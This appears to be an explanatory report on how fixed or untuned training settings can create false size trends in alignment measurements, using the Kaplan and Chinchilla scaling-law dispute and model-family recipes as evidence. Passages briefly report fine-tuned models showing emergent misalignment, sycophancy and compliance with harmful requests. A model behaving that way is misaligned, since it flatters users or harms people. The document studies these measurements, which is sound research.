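# How much apparent scaling of alignment properties is untuned optimization

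## How training settings can imitate an effect of model size

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, called parameters. A model's size, written $N$, is its number of parameters. Published models range from a few million parameters to hundreds of billions or more.

An alignment property is a measured behaviour that bears on whether a model acts as people want it to. Examples are truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), robustness to prompts written to draw out harmful answers, and the share of misaligned answers a model gives after further training. Researchers often measure such a property in models of different sizes and plot it against model size, $N$. The pattern in that plot is a size trend. If the property gets worse as models grow, researchers call the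 trend inverse scaling.

People care about size trends mostly because they want to predict how future models will behave. If larger models flatter their users more, the next generation will probably flatter them even more, and a fix that works at 1 billion parameters (1B) may fail at 100B. But researchers can't change the parameter count $N$ alone, because every model needs its own training run with dozens of settings, and settings that work well for a small model can work badly for a large one. Part of a size trend may therefore reflect how well each model was trained.

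### How developers train a model

*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage pipeline in which pretraining is followed by post-training. Pretraining runs the network on a very large body of text and lowers its loss, a number that measures how badly it predicts the next token. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which continues training on prompts paired with good answers. Preference training then uses judgments about which of two answers is better. Some methods adjust the model directly on these comparisons, and others use reinforcement learning, where the model generates answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

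Many fine-tuning studies save money by using low-rank adapters (LoRA). This method freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices, whose capacity depends on a number called the rank. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that adapters with 3.1–12.6% as many trainable parameters as full fine-tuning recovered a median 98% of its improvement.

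Most of these runs use an optimizer called AdamW. At each step it changes the parameters $\theta$ twice, as Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) write it out in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*:

$$\theta' = \theta - \gamma\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}, \qquad \theta_{\text{next}} = \theta' - \gamma\lambda\theta$$

Here $\hat m$ and $\hat v$ are running averages of the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and of its square. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The learning rate $\gamma$ sets how far the parameters move, and the weight decay $\lambda$ shrinks every parameter slightly toward zero.

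Batch size is the amount of text the optimizer averages over before each step. The learning rate usually follows a schedule. Warmup raises it from near zero over the first steps, and most schedules lower it again later. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, which in pretraining means the starting parameters and the order of the data, as *PolyPythias* (2025) defines it.

A stability trick is any measure that keeps training from diverging, which happens when the loss rises and does not recover. Examples include warmup, gradient clipping (which caps the gradient's size), query-key normalization (which keeps attention scores from growing too large), and restarting from an earlier checkpoint after a loss spike.

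A hyperparameter is any number that developers set before training, such as the learning rate. The training recipe is everything they choose except model size: data, number of steps, optimizer, hyperparameters, schedule and stability tricks. A model family is a set of models of several sizes released together under one name, which may be trained with different recipes.

### Two conditions for a false trend

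At least in fine-tuning, training settings can change an alignment property while model size stays fixed, which they must do to imitate an effect of size. Emergent misalignment, for example, is the tendency of some models to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects after fine-tuning on a narrow task such as writing insecure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced it in OpenAI's GPT-4o and found that lowering the learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment while keeping 97.7% of the performance on the coding task. The paper attributes the effect to overtraining, meaning fine-tuning that continues after the model has learned the intended task. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) also found that smaller learning rates did less damage to the safety of Qwen3-8B, an open model. At a rate of 1e-5, harmful prompts succeeded only 13.9% of the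 time even after fine-tuning on the riskiest subset of the data.

The random seed used in fine-tuning can change a model's safety score. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a 1B Llama model five times on the same harmless instruction data with identical settings. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 0.73 of unsafe requests with one seed and 0.82 with another, though random sampling of the answers may account for some of the gap. A nine-point difference between a small model and a large one, each trained once, could therefore be random variation rather than an effect of size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that the seed can also determine whether a capability appears to grow smoothly with size or to arrive suddenly. Pretraining seems less sensitive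 to the seed. *PolyPythias* found mostly consistent behaviour, with some outliers, across fifty runs at five sizes from 14M to 410M parameters, but those runs tested language ability and not alignment.

The other condition is that the best settings differ between sizes. In pretraining they clearly do. Haas, Bordt and colleagues, in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, note that the best learning rate commonly falls roughly as one over the square root of the network's width, the number of units in a layer. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained 3,700 models and fitted

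$$\gamma^*(N,D) = 1.79\,N^{-0.713}D^{0.307}, \qquad B^*(D) = 0.58\,D^{0.571}$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $B^*$ the best batch size in tokens. By this formula, a model with ten times the parameters and the same data needs a learning rate about five times lower. If the data grows tenfold too, the rate should fall by a factor of about 2.5. The loss is bowl-shaped around the optimum with a fairly flat floor, so a small miss costs little. A miss by a factor of ten is another matter.

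When models are fine-tuned with adapters, one learning rate can work across a wide range of sizes. O'Neill and colleagues swept learning rates for nine models from 0.6B to 32B parameters and found that the best adapter rate was 1e-3 at every size. Using that rate for all of them raised the loss by less than 0.01 nats compared with tuning each case. But at 3e-3 training became unstable, mostly in the larger models, and an 8B Llama model failed to improve on its starting point in 16 combinations of dataset and batch size. A study run only at that rate would have found a large effect of model size that was due to the learning rate. The consistency across sizes may also depend on holding the adapter's shape constant, since *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) shows that under some configurations the best rate falls in inverse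 proportion to the adapter's rank.

The learning rate is the setting most worth tuning. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) reports that, for one variant of low-rank adapters, tuning the batch size with the learning rate fixed at 2e-5 gave an accuracy of at most 16.1%, while tuning the learning rate gave about 20.6% at each of three fixed batch sizes. The best learning rate also rose with batch size, so if a study changes the batch size between model sizes but keeps the same learning rate, its models will differ in how well tuned they are as well as in size.

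### Three meanings of "same recipe"

When a paper reports that all its models were trained with the same recipe, this may mean that every hyperparameter had the same value at every model size. Yano and colleagues used the same peak learning rate, 3e-4, to pretrain both their 1B and 8B models.

It may also mean that one procedure produced different hyperparameter values. A transfer rule is a formula that sets a large model's hyperparameters from those tuned on small ones. For example, *Dobb* (2026) swept learning rates at four small sizes, fitted a power law to the best values, and extrapolated to 772M and 1.56B parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein set a learning rate for each model with what they call established scaling heuristics. A rule keeps models comparable only to the extent that it is accurate. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling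 for LLM Training* that the usual straight-line rules predict too low a rate at larger scales.

The researchers may instead have tuned the settings separately at each size, with the same search and the same standard of success. Haas and colleagues describe this as typical practice for the learning rate. The chosen values then differ across sizes, but this is arguably the fairest way to compare them.

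*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) deliberately fine-tuned models to misbehave, at 7–20B and at 70B parameters. The 70B models got lower learning rates "to ensure stable convergence" and, because of cost, one seed instead of five. Most also got more passes through the data (20 instead of 10 for sycophancy). These are sensible engineering choices, but any of them could cause a difference between the 70B models and the smaller ones.

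Readers often cannot check which meaning applies. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws, the formulas that relate performance to model size and data. Of these, 40 described their training setup and only 17 released scores or checkpoints. Training settings partly explain one major dispute in that literature, over how to divide computing power between model size and data.

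### The fixed-recipe curve, the tuned curve and the artifact

Write the alignment property as $A(N,h)$, where $h$ stands for the hyperparameters. The fixed-recipe curve uses one setting $h_0$ at every size. The tuned curve uses the setting $h^*(N)$ that minimizes some stated criterion $C$ at each size:

$$F(N)=A(N,h_0), \qquad T(N)=A\big(N,h^*(N)\big), \qquad h^*(N)=\arg\min_h C(N,h)$$

The optimization artifact is the slope of $F$ minus the slope of $T$, both per tenfold increase in $N$. It is the part of the trend that disappears when tuning replaces the fixed recipe.

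In an invented example, well-trained models give bad answers 20% of the time at 0.1B, 1B and 10B parameters, so size has no effect. The best learning rate is 1e-3 at 0.1B, 3.2e-4 at 1B and 1e-4 at 10B. A wrong learning rate raises the share of bad answers by 20 percentage points times the square of the error, measured in factors of ten. A learning rate ten times too high or too low therefore adds 20 points, and one off by a factor of 3.2 adds about 5.

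| Learning rate (invented data) | 0.1B | 1B | 10B | Apparent finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned at each size | 20% | 20% | 20% | Size has no effect |
| 1e-4 everywhere | 40% | 25% | 20% | Larger models are better |
| 1e-3 everywhere | 20% | 25% | 40% | Inverse scaling |
| 3.2e-4 everywhere | 25% | 20% | 25% | A U shape |

Three laboratories could each run these experiments honestly with a single recipe and publish incompatible findings. The artifact is −10 points per tenfold increase in model size at a learning rate of 1e-4 and +10 points at 1e-3. For the U shape it is zero, because a straight line through those points is level, so it helps to compare the curves point by point as well. Mistuning can also hide a real trend. If the true rates were 20, 30 and 40%, a fixed learning rate of 1e-4 would give 40, 35 and 40%, which looks like almost no trend.

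A similar effect appears in real data, though for loss rather than an alignment property. O'Neill and colleagues fitted a power law to the loss of six model sizes after full fine-tuning. On one of their four datasets, replacing the fixed default learning rate with the best rate at each size changed the exponent from 0.51 to 0.33. The default had raised loss by only about 0.005 nats on average across the datasets. With only six points, both exponents are very uncertain, but a fitted slope is clearly more sensitive to tuning than the individual losses are.

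### Tuned for what

The tuned curve depends on the criterion $C$. The usual criterion is training or validation loss, but the settings that minimize it may not be best for anything else. Han and colleagues varied weight decay in pretraining. For their 0.5B and 1B Llama-style models, a value of 0.5 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 1.0 gave the best results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. For a model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, the best values were 0.1 for pretraining loss and 0.3 for results after fine-tuning.

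Yano and colleagues pretrained 1B and 8B models under seven versions of the learning-rate schedule, fine-tuned them all, and scored them on TruthfulQA, an alignment benchmark that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Scores varied across schedules by 3.2 points at 1B and 2.6 points at 8B. Under any one schedule, the 8B model scored only 0.3 to 1.1 points lower than the 1B model. The schedule that never lowers the learning rate had the worst pretraining loss at both sizes and the best truthfulness. The direction of the trend with size therefore depends on how the schedule is chosen. The score rises from 40.2 to 40.6 with size if each model uses the schedule with the lowest pretraining loss, but falls from 43.4 to 42.5 if each uses the schedule with the best truthfulness. Differences this small may be noise, and the 8B models also had more data and larger batches.

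A little calculus shows when the choice matters most. Let $x=\log_{10}N$ and let $u$ be the logarithm of the learning rate, with $u^*(x)$ its tuned value. At the size where the fixed rate happens to equal the tuned one,

$$\frac{dF}{dx}-\frac{dT}{dx} = -\,\frac{\partial A}{\partial u}\cdot\frac{du^*}{dx}$$

In the invented example, the property and the criterion are both at their best at the same setting, so $\partial A/\partial u$ is zero there and small errors in $u$ barely change the property. Misalignment from fine-tuning seems to behave differently, because it keeps rising with the learning rate past the point where the model has learned its task. Where the best learning rate also falls with model size, using a fixed rate will make larger models look worse than they would if the rate were tuned for each size.

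If training settings are chosen by the alignment property itself, a learning rate close to zero can look good because the model has learned no misalignment, even though it has not learned the task either. The criterion therefore needs a minimum level of task performance. Loss is a fair stand-in for that performance within limits. O'Neill and colleagues found that lower validation loss went with higher judged quality when model, dataset and method were held fixed (rank correlations from −0.38 to −0.88), but the relation did not hold across model families.

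### Other differences that travel with size

Tuning cannot remove every confound:

- Larger models often train on more tokens, and training compute, roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, grows with both, so a trend in $N$ may be a trend in data or compute.
- Developers may give different sizes different data, especially in post-training, where a small model sometimes learns from a larger one's answers.
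- Larger models are more capable in general, and a better grasp of the test questions can change a score with no change in the disposition that the test is meant to measure.
- A weak model may be unable to show the behaviour at all, and so look safe. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes how settings can produce this too: after five passes through the fine-tuning data, the models' compliance with harmful requests often dropped to zero, apparently because their capabilities had collapsed.

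## How tuning changed the scaling law for compute-optimal model size

One optimization artifact has been measured unusually well, though it concerns pretraining loss and not an alignment property. Two teams estimated how large a model should be for a given amount of training compute, and their estimates differed enough to change how laboratories spent their budgets. A third team then replicated the earlier study, corrected its method one piece at a time, and recorded how much each correction changed the result.

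### Two answers to one question

Since training compute is roughly $6ND$, a developer with a fixed budget $C$ can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of it. Somewhere in between is the size that reaches the lowest loss, the compute-optimal size $N^*$. Both teams described its growth with a power law:

$$N^*(C) \propto C^{a}, \qquad D^*(C) \propto C^{1-a}$$

An exponent $a$ of 0.5 means that with ten times the compute, the model should be 3.2 times as large and trained on 3.2 times as much text. At 0.73, the model should be 5.4 times as large and trained on only 1.9 times as much text.

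In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of up to 1.5B parameters. In their raw results, optimal model size grew with compute with an exponent of about 0.88. They knew that using one batch size for every run had made training inefficient, so they estimated how much compute each run would have needed with much smaller batches and lowered the exponent to 0.73. They advised spending most new compute on larger models, which influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

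Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models from 70M to 16B parameters in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and estimated the exponent in three ways, getting 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. The 0.46 may reflect a problem in the curve fitting. Besiroglu and colleagues redid that fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), and their constants imply 0.51.

These differences become very large at high compute budgets. Hoffmann's team tested their law by training Chinchilla, a 70B model. For the same compute, the raw 2020 law gives an optimal size of about 3.8 trillion parameters, and the adjusted law gives about 800 billion. Chinchilla used as much compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and trained on over four times the text. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, against Gopher's 60.0%. At a smaller budget of $10^{21}$ operations,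 a 2.8B model also reached a lower loss than a 4.7B model, which is roughly the optimal size under the older law.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the older law's error to the learning-rate schedule. The earlier team had used one long schedule for every run and measured the loss partway through, while the learning rate was still high. A short run would have reached a lower loss on the same text if its schedule had matched its length, so short runs looked worse than they should have. This could bias the estimate of how much text is best at small compute budgets. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a schedule more than 25% too long noticeably raises the loss, but they did not show that it changes the exponent.

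### One correction at a time

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested that explanation and several others in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5M to 901M parameters, in over 900 runs. At each compute budget, they estimated the best model size from the losses of several sizes, then fitted the exponent to those optima. They started with an imitation of the original recipe and changed it in steps, using two web text datasets, RefinedWeb and OpenWebText2.

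| Cumulative corrections | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Change | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the original study | 0.835 | | 0.864 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.706 | −0.129 | 0.699 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten warmup for small models | 0.602 | −0.104 | 0.603 | 7 to 50 |
| Match the decay to each run's length | 0.571 | −0.031 | 0.574 | 10 to 39 |
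| Set learning rate, batch size and $\beta_2$ by size, without decay | 0.497 | −0.074 | 0.518 | 14 to 16 |

The last column gives the range of optimal tokens-per-parameter ratios across compute budgets. Under the original recipe, the optimal ratio seemed to fall from over a thousand for small models to under ten for large ones. After all the corrections, it barely changes with compute.

The first correction changes only how parameters and compute are counted. A language model's last layer turns its internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the original study left this layer out of both counts. The omission removes 94% of the parameters of the smallest model that Porian and colleagues trained, but only 8% of the largest. This greatly understates the size and compute of small models, which makes the best model size appear to grow faster with compute than it does.

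The other corrections change how the models train. The original warmup lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.57B tokens, at every model size. The corrected warmup lasts as many tokens as the model has parameters, which shortens it by a factor of about 300 for the 5M model and less than 2 for the 901M model.

Matching the learning rate decay to each run's length was the change Hoffmann's team had expected to matter. The original schedule lowered the learning rate over 131B tokens, but the best runs at these budgets used at most 10B, so their learning rate hardly decayed. Correcting this changed the exponent by only 0.031. The 95% confidence intervals before and after the change meet at 0.59, so even that small effect is uncertain.

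In the last step, Porian and colleagues gave each model size its own learning rate, batch size and $\beta_2$, which controls how quickly old values fade from AdamW's running average of squared gradients. At 0.95 the average covers roughly the last 20 steps, and at 0.99 roughly the last 100. Small batches need the longer average because their gradients are noisier.

On RefinedWeb, the exponent fell by 0.338. Changes to accounting contributed 0.129 of the drop, and changes to training contributed 0.209, or 62%. On OpenWebText2, training's share was 52%. The part of the drop due to training is an optimization artifact in the sense defined earlier, except that it affects an exponent rather than the slope of an alignment property.

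### Why a shared recipe tilted the trend

The original settings worked better for large models than for small ones. At small compute budgets, the number of tokens that would otherwise have been best was close to or below the length of the warmup, so a model trained on that many tokens would have spent all or nearly all of its run at learning rates that were still rising. It was better to train a smaller model for longer, so that it got past the warmup. At large budgets, the same warmup was a small part of the run and did little harm.

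Suppose, as an invented example, that the true optimum is 20 tokens per parameter at two compute budgets that differ by a factor of 10,000. The best model size then grows 100-fold between them, which gives an exponent of 0.5. Now suppose a long warmup forces the small-budget run to use five times as much text. Compute is fixed, so the model must be five times smaller. The best size now appears to grow 500-fold, and the exponent rises to 0.67. A bad setting changes the exponent only when it affects some sizes more than others. If the warmup had made the best size five times smaller at both budgets, the exponent would have stayed at 0.5.

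Batch size had a similar effect. With the original batch of about 524,000 tokens, a 5M model trained on 20 tokens per parameter takes only about 200 steps, compared with about 2,500 with the batch that Porian and colleagues chose for it. A 901M model takes over 30,000 steps even with the original batch, and its tuned batch is larger. The imitation used a learning rate of 3e-3 at every size, which was more than four times too low for the smallest model, whose tuned rate was 1.3e-2, and nearly right for the largest, whose tuned rate was 2.4e-3.

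At low compute, shortening the warmup and tuning the optimizer each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats per token, a large reduction, but they barely helped at the largest budgets. Learning-rate decay lowered the loss more as compute grew but hardly changed which model size was best, so a setting's effect on loss is a poor guide to its effect on how the best model size grows with compute.

Porian and colleagues found that the curves of best loss against compute from the imitation and the fully corrected runs nearly overlap, so plotting them would not have exposed the problem. The long warmup and large batches made the loss at a given budget look too high, and leaving the last layer out of the compute count made the budget look too small. These errors happened to cancel in that plot, but both pushed the exponent up.

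### How firm the split is

The figures of 0.129 for accounting and 0.209 for training come from applying the corrections in one particular order. Porian and colleagues also tried tuning the optimizer first, keeping the original warmup and the original way of counting. This lowered the exponent by 0.118 from the starting point, to 0.717, whereas the same tuning lowered it by 0.074 when applied last. The 0.717 is very close to the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues had calculated by adjusting for batch size.

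Part of the difference between 0.118 and 0.074 comes from the decay schedule. The final runs use a constant learning rate, so the last step both tunes the optimizer and removes the decay that the previous step added. A fairer comparison starts from the exponent after the warmup correction, 0.602, where the runs also had almost no decay. Tuning then contributes 0.105, which is closer to 0.118. On this reading, the contribution of tuning looks reasonably stable, but the split between accounting and warmup still depends on the order in which the corrections are applied.

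The imitation also used one learning rate for all model sizes, whereas Kaplan and colleagues used a rule of thumb that lowered it from about 1.3e-3 at 1M parameters to 3.5e-4 at 1B, because larger models diverged at higher rates. The last correction therefore measures the artifact in a recipe somewhat less adapted to size than theirs. However, they noted as a caveat that short runs might tolerate higher learning rates, which they had not tried.

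Porian and colleagues searched settings on models from 5M to 108M parameters, then fitted a formula for the best learning rate and batch size. They applied this formula to all 16 model sizes rather than searching separately at each size. In a check at 901M, the predicted settings gave a lower loss than 12 alternatives. Halving the learning rate there raised the loss by only 0.004, and doubling it raised the loss by 0.021.

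A more serious worry is that the search may have favoured the newer law, because it trained every model on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that law recommends. Porian and colleagues used the intermediate losses from the search to estimate the effect of ideal tuning at other ratios. The exponent moved by less than 0.032, away from the older law. The estimate covers only the smaller models and compute budgets, but tuning matters most there.

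### A rival explanation based on counting

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, give parameter counting a much larger role. Their main argument needs no new training runs. They took the formula that Hoffmann's team had fitted for loss as a function of model size and data,

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $E$ is the loss that no model can remove and the other constants come from the fit. They then rewrote it to leave out embedding parameters, the ones that represent the vocabulary and positions, as the original study had done. Below about 10M remaining parameters, the omitted ones make up more than half of the model. When they simulated training over the original range of sizes, the best-fitting exponent was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which version of the constants they used. A person who believed the newer law completely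 could therefore have found something close to 0.73 just by counting differently and studying small models.

Pearce and Song also trained five models of 0.8M to 4.6M parameters. With the best learning rate for each size, the exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. When they counted all parameters but used one learning rate for every size, it was 0.58. In these experiments, leaving out the embeddings raised the exponent by 0.25, and using one learning rate for every size raised it by 0.09.

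These results conflict with the other split less than they seem to. Pearce and Song tried to explain 0.73, but the original team had already removed the effect of large batches from that figure. Porian and colleagues started from the raw result near 0.88, so they had more optimization error to find. How parameters are counted also matters most in tiny models, where the vocabulary takes up most of the parameters. The five-model experiment is weak evidence about larger scales, particularly since those models had a context length of only 16 tokens. The simulation covers the whole original range, but it assumes the newer law from the start, so it cannot reveal a training problem such as the long warmup.

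Both teams found that a shared learning rate or set of optimizer settings inflated the exponent. They also agree that failing to match the decay schedule to each run was not the main cause. Hoffmann's team had reasonably proposed that explanation, and the flaw was real, but it accounted for little of the gap.

### What happens when nobody sweeps the learning rate

In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li and colleagues isolated the effect of the learning rate using their own models of 12M to 1B parameters. For each combination of model size and data, their baseline tried several rates, each at most a factor of two from the next, and kept the best. The best rate was 4e-3 for the 12M models and 1e-3 for the 1B models. They then refitted the scaling law using the same rate for every model, first 1e-3, then 2e-3, then 4e-3. The fitted laws differed greatly.

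Neither a close fit nor agreement with earlier work showed that the models were well trained at every size. Using 1e-3 everywhere gave the smallest fitting error of any version, including the properly tuned one, and using 4e-3 everywhere gave the closest match to the law from Hoffmann's team. A researcher could have defended either choice on those grounds.

When Li and colleagues skipped the selection and fitted the law to all runs at all learning rates, they were surprised to get nearly the same law as with the full search. One possible reason is that every size then includes both good and bad rates, so the average penalty is similar across sizes and changes the level of the curve more than its slope. If so, pooling the runs should work only when the range of rates surrounds the optimum about equally well at every size. Relying on pooling without checking this would be risky, but the result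 suggests that a few runs per size with deliberately varied learning rates can be more informative than a single run with a default setting.

The fitted law depends on the range of model sizes included as well as on tuning. It shifted a lot when Li and colleagues left out every model above about 100M parameters.

### From loss to behaviour

The mechanism should carry over to alignment properties wherever the two conditions for a false trend hold. A study that uses the same warmup, batch size and learning rate for all models from 10M to 1B parameters could train its smallest models poorly, as the original scaling study did. If poorly trained models are less truthful, for example, truthfulness will seem to rise faster with size than it does.

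Poor tuning can bias scaling results in either direction. In these pretraining experiments it hurt the small models, but in the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, an excessive learning rate destabilized mostly the larger ones. Better tuning therefore does not always help small models more.

Everyone agrees that lower loss is better, so researchers can compare settings and keep those with the lowest loss. Bad settings can only raise loss above the best achievable value, but they can either raise or lower sycophancy and misalignment, so the lowest score on those measures doesn't identify the best settings.

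Porian and colleagues estimated the random variation in loss at about 0.002 for their better models on RefinedWeb, which was small enough for them to separate effects of a few hundredths in the exponent. Safety scores vary a lot between fine-tuning seeds, so splitting an alignment trend into causes this finely would probably take many runs at each size.

Two alignment properties responded differently to the change in training between Gopher and Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues tested both models on TruthfulQA without giving them example answers, and Chinchilla scored 43.6% while Gopher scored 29.5%. But when each model wrote 25,000 passages without a prompt, an automatic classifier gave them almost the same average toxicity, 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher on a scale from 0 to 1.

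The smaller model scored 14 points higher on truthfulness with a quarter of the parameters, so a plot of only these two models by size would make truthfulness appear to fall with scale. But the smaller model was also trained on over four times as much text, with a different version of the optimizer and a peak learning rate 2.5 times higher. Comparing the two models can't separate the effects of these differences, though the extra text probably caused much of the gain.

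## What model families and scaling studies hold fixed across sizes

Researchers who plot an alignment property against model size often test an existing model family instead of training their own. Models in the same family usually have more in common than Gopher and Chinchilla did, but how much more depends on the developer.

### What the developers disclose

OpenAI's GPT-3 is the best documented of the early families. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) gives the learning rate and batch size of all eight models. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021) describes in an appendix how Anthropic pretrained seven research models for its early alignment work. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2023) covers a family that the research group EleutherAI built to study scale.

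The table also includes a newer family because *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents the changes between sizes in unusual detail. The entries for Meta's Llama 3 and the open OLMo 2 family come second-hand from *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025). "Not reported" means the published training details omit an item, while "not checked" means the developer may or may not have disclosed it.

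| Family | Tokens per size | Learning rate | Batch size in tokens | How chosen | Stability tricks at some sizes only | Small models distilled from large ones | Same post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 125M–175B | 300B at every size | 6e-4, falling to 6e-5 | 0.5M, rising to 3.2M | Gradient noise guided batch size; search for the rate not reported | Length of batch ramp depends on size | Not reported | None (base models) |
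| Anthropic, 13M–52B | 400B at every size | Not in pretraining appendix | Not in pretraining appendix | Fixed model shape; training similar to GPT-3's | Not in pretraining appendix | Not in pretraining appendix | Not checked |
| PaLM, 8B–540B | Not checked | Not checked | Rises during training | Not checked | Restarts and skipped data at 540B; other sizes not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
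| Pythia, 70M–12B | 300B at every size | 1e-3, falling to 1.2e-4 | 2.1M at every size | Mostly GPT-3's settings, with a uniform batch | Not reported | Not reported | None (base models) |
| K2-Horizon, 0.9B–375B | 5T at 0.9B, 15T at 375B, 22T at the other four | 8e-4, falling to 1.4e-4 | 8.4M, 19.9M or 33.6M | Rule fitted to small models | Modified normalization at four sizes; 1 to 43 rollbacks per model | 0.9B distilled in post-training; size of teachers not checked | No |
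| Llama 3 | Not checked | 3e-4 at 8B | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| OLMo 2 | Not checked | 3e-4 at 7B | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Gemma | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

The eight GPT-3 models used different learning rates but the same optimizer constants, gradient clipping and weight decay. The learning rate warmed up over 375M tokens, about 0.1% of training, so overlong warmup, which distorted the work of Kaplan and colleagues, can't have done much harm here.

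The batch size also grew during training, from 32,000 tokens to its full value over the first 4B to 12B tokens, depending on model size. Brown and colleagues don't say how long the increase lasted for each model. PaLM's batch size grew too, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023). *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (2026) found that most recent open models change batch size during training, mostly in steps chosen by rule of thumb.

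Brown and colleagues used the gradient noise scale, which estimates how much the gradient varies between samples of data, to help choose batch sizes. For the learning rate, they cite earlier findings that larger models need lower values, but they don't describe a search at each size. The family's settings are therefore sensible but not known to have been tuned for each size.

When every size is trained on the same amount of text, larger models get fewer tokens per parameter. The smallest GPT-3 model was trained on 2,400 tokens per parameter and the largest on 1.7, while Hoffmann's team recommended about 20. In Anthropic's series, the ratio falls from about 30,000 at 13M parameters to under 8 at 52B. Trends in these families therefore show the effect of increasing size without increasing data, and may not carry over to developers who increase both.

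### Pythia: identical data and inherited learning rates

Biderman and colleagues trained eight sizes of Pythia on the same text in the same order. They also trained a second copy of the family on a deduplicated version of that text, making about one and a half passes through it to reach the same 300B tokens. They chose consistency across sizes over the best performance for each model.

Pythia's learning rate still changes with size, and it mostly matches GPT-3's. The rates are the same at the five sizes where a Pythia model has the same depth and width as a GPT-3 model, but most of the batch sizes differ. GPT-3's two smallest models used batches of 0.5M tokens, and the matching Pythia models, 160M and 410M, used batches about four times as large. Pythia's batch is about twice as large as GPT-3's at 1.4B and 2.8B, and roughly equal at 6.9B. If the best learning rate rises with batch size,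 as it did in the adapter experiments described earlier, Pythia's small models are further below their best rate than its large ones.

Between Pythia's 160M and 1B models, the number of parameters outside the vocabulary layers grows about 9.5-fold, while the learning rate only halves. The formula from *Predictable Scale* would lower the rate about fivefold with the data held fixed, and the square-root rule in *K2-Horizon* would lower it about threefold. By either rule, the rate is too low for Pythia's small models or too high for its large ones. The effect on behaviour may be small, because loss changes little near the best rate, but nobody seems to have measured that effect for an alignment property.

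Biderman and colleagues expected their small models to perform worse because of a layer arrangement that other teams advise against below 6B parameters, and the usual view was that large batches would hurt them too. They looked for both problems and found neither. All sizes performed about as well as comparable models from OPT, an earlier family from Meta.

This comparison would reveal a badly failed run, but not whether the learning rates are good. OPT used the same rates at similar sizes, 3e-4 near 400M parameters and 2e-4 near 1.4B, according to *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*. If those rates are poor, both families would perform worse and still match each other.

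Pythia's first release allows a partial check of whether differences in training settings across sizes affect results. The 160M, 410M and 1.4B models used batches of 4M tokens, while the others used 2M. The learning rate decayed to zero for the 6.9B and 12B models, but only to 10% of its peak for the rest. Biderman and colleagues then retrained the whole family without these differences, and their findings on memorization, gender bias and word frequency still held.

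Both releases remain public, so a researcher who finds an alignment trend in one can check whether it appears in the other. The repeated runs in *PolyPythias* also help show whether a difference between sizes is larger than the variation between runs, at least up to 410M parameters.

A proper learning-rate search would also be feasible for most of the family. Training one model at each of the five sizes up to 1.4B took about 16,000 GPU-hours, less than a quarter of the 72,300 used to train the 12B model.

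### PaLM: loss spikes at the largest size

Google's PaLM family has models of 8B, 62B and 540B parameters. *COPUS* (2026) describes roughly 20 loss spikes during training of the 540B model. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023) reports that the PaLM team restarted training from a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches of data. The skipped data caused no spikes when it was used later in training, so the data alone did not cause the original ones. Neither paper reports whether the 8B and 62B models needed restarts.

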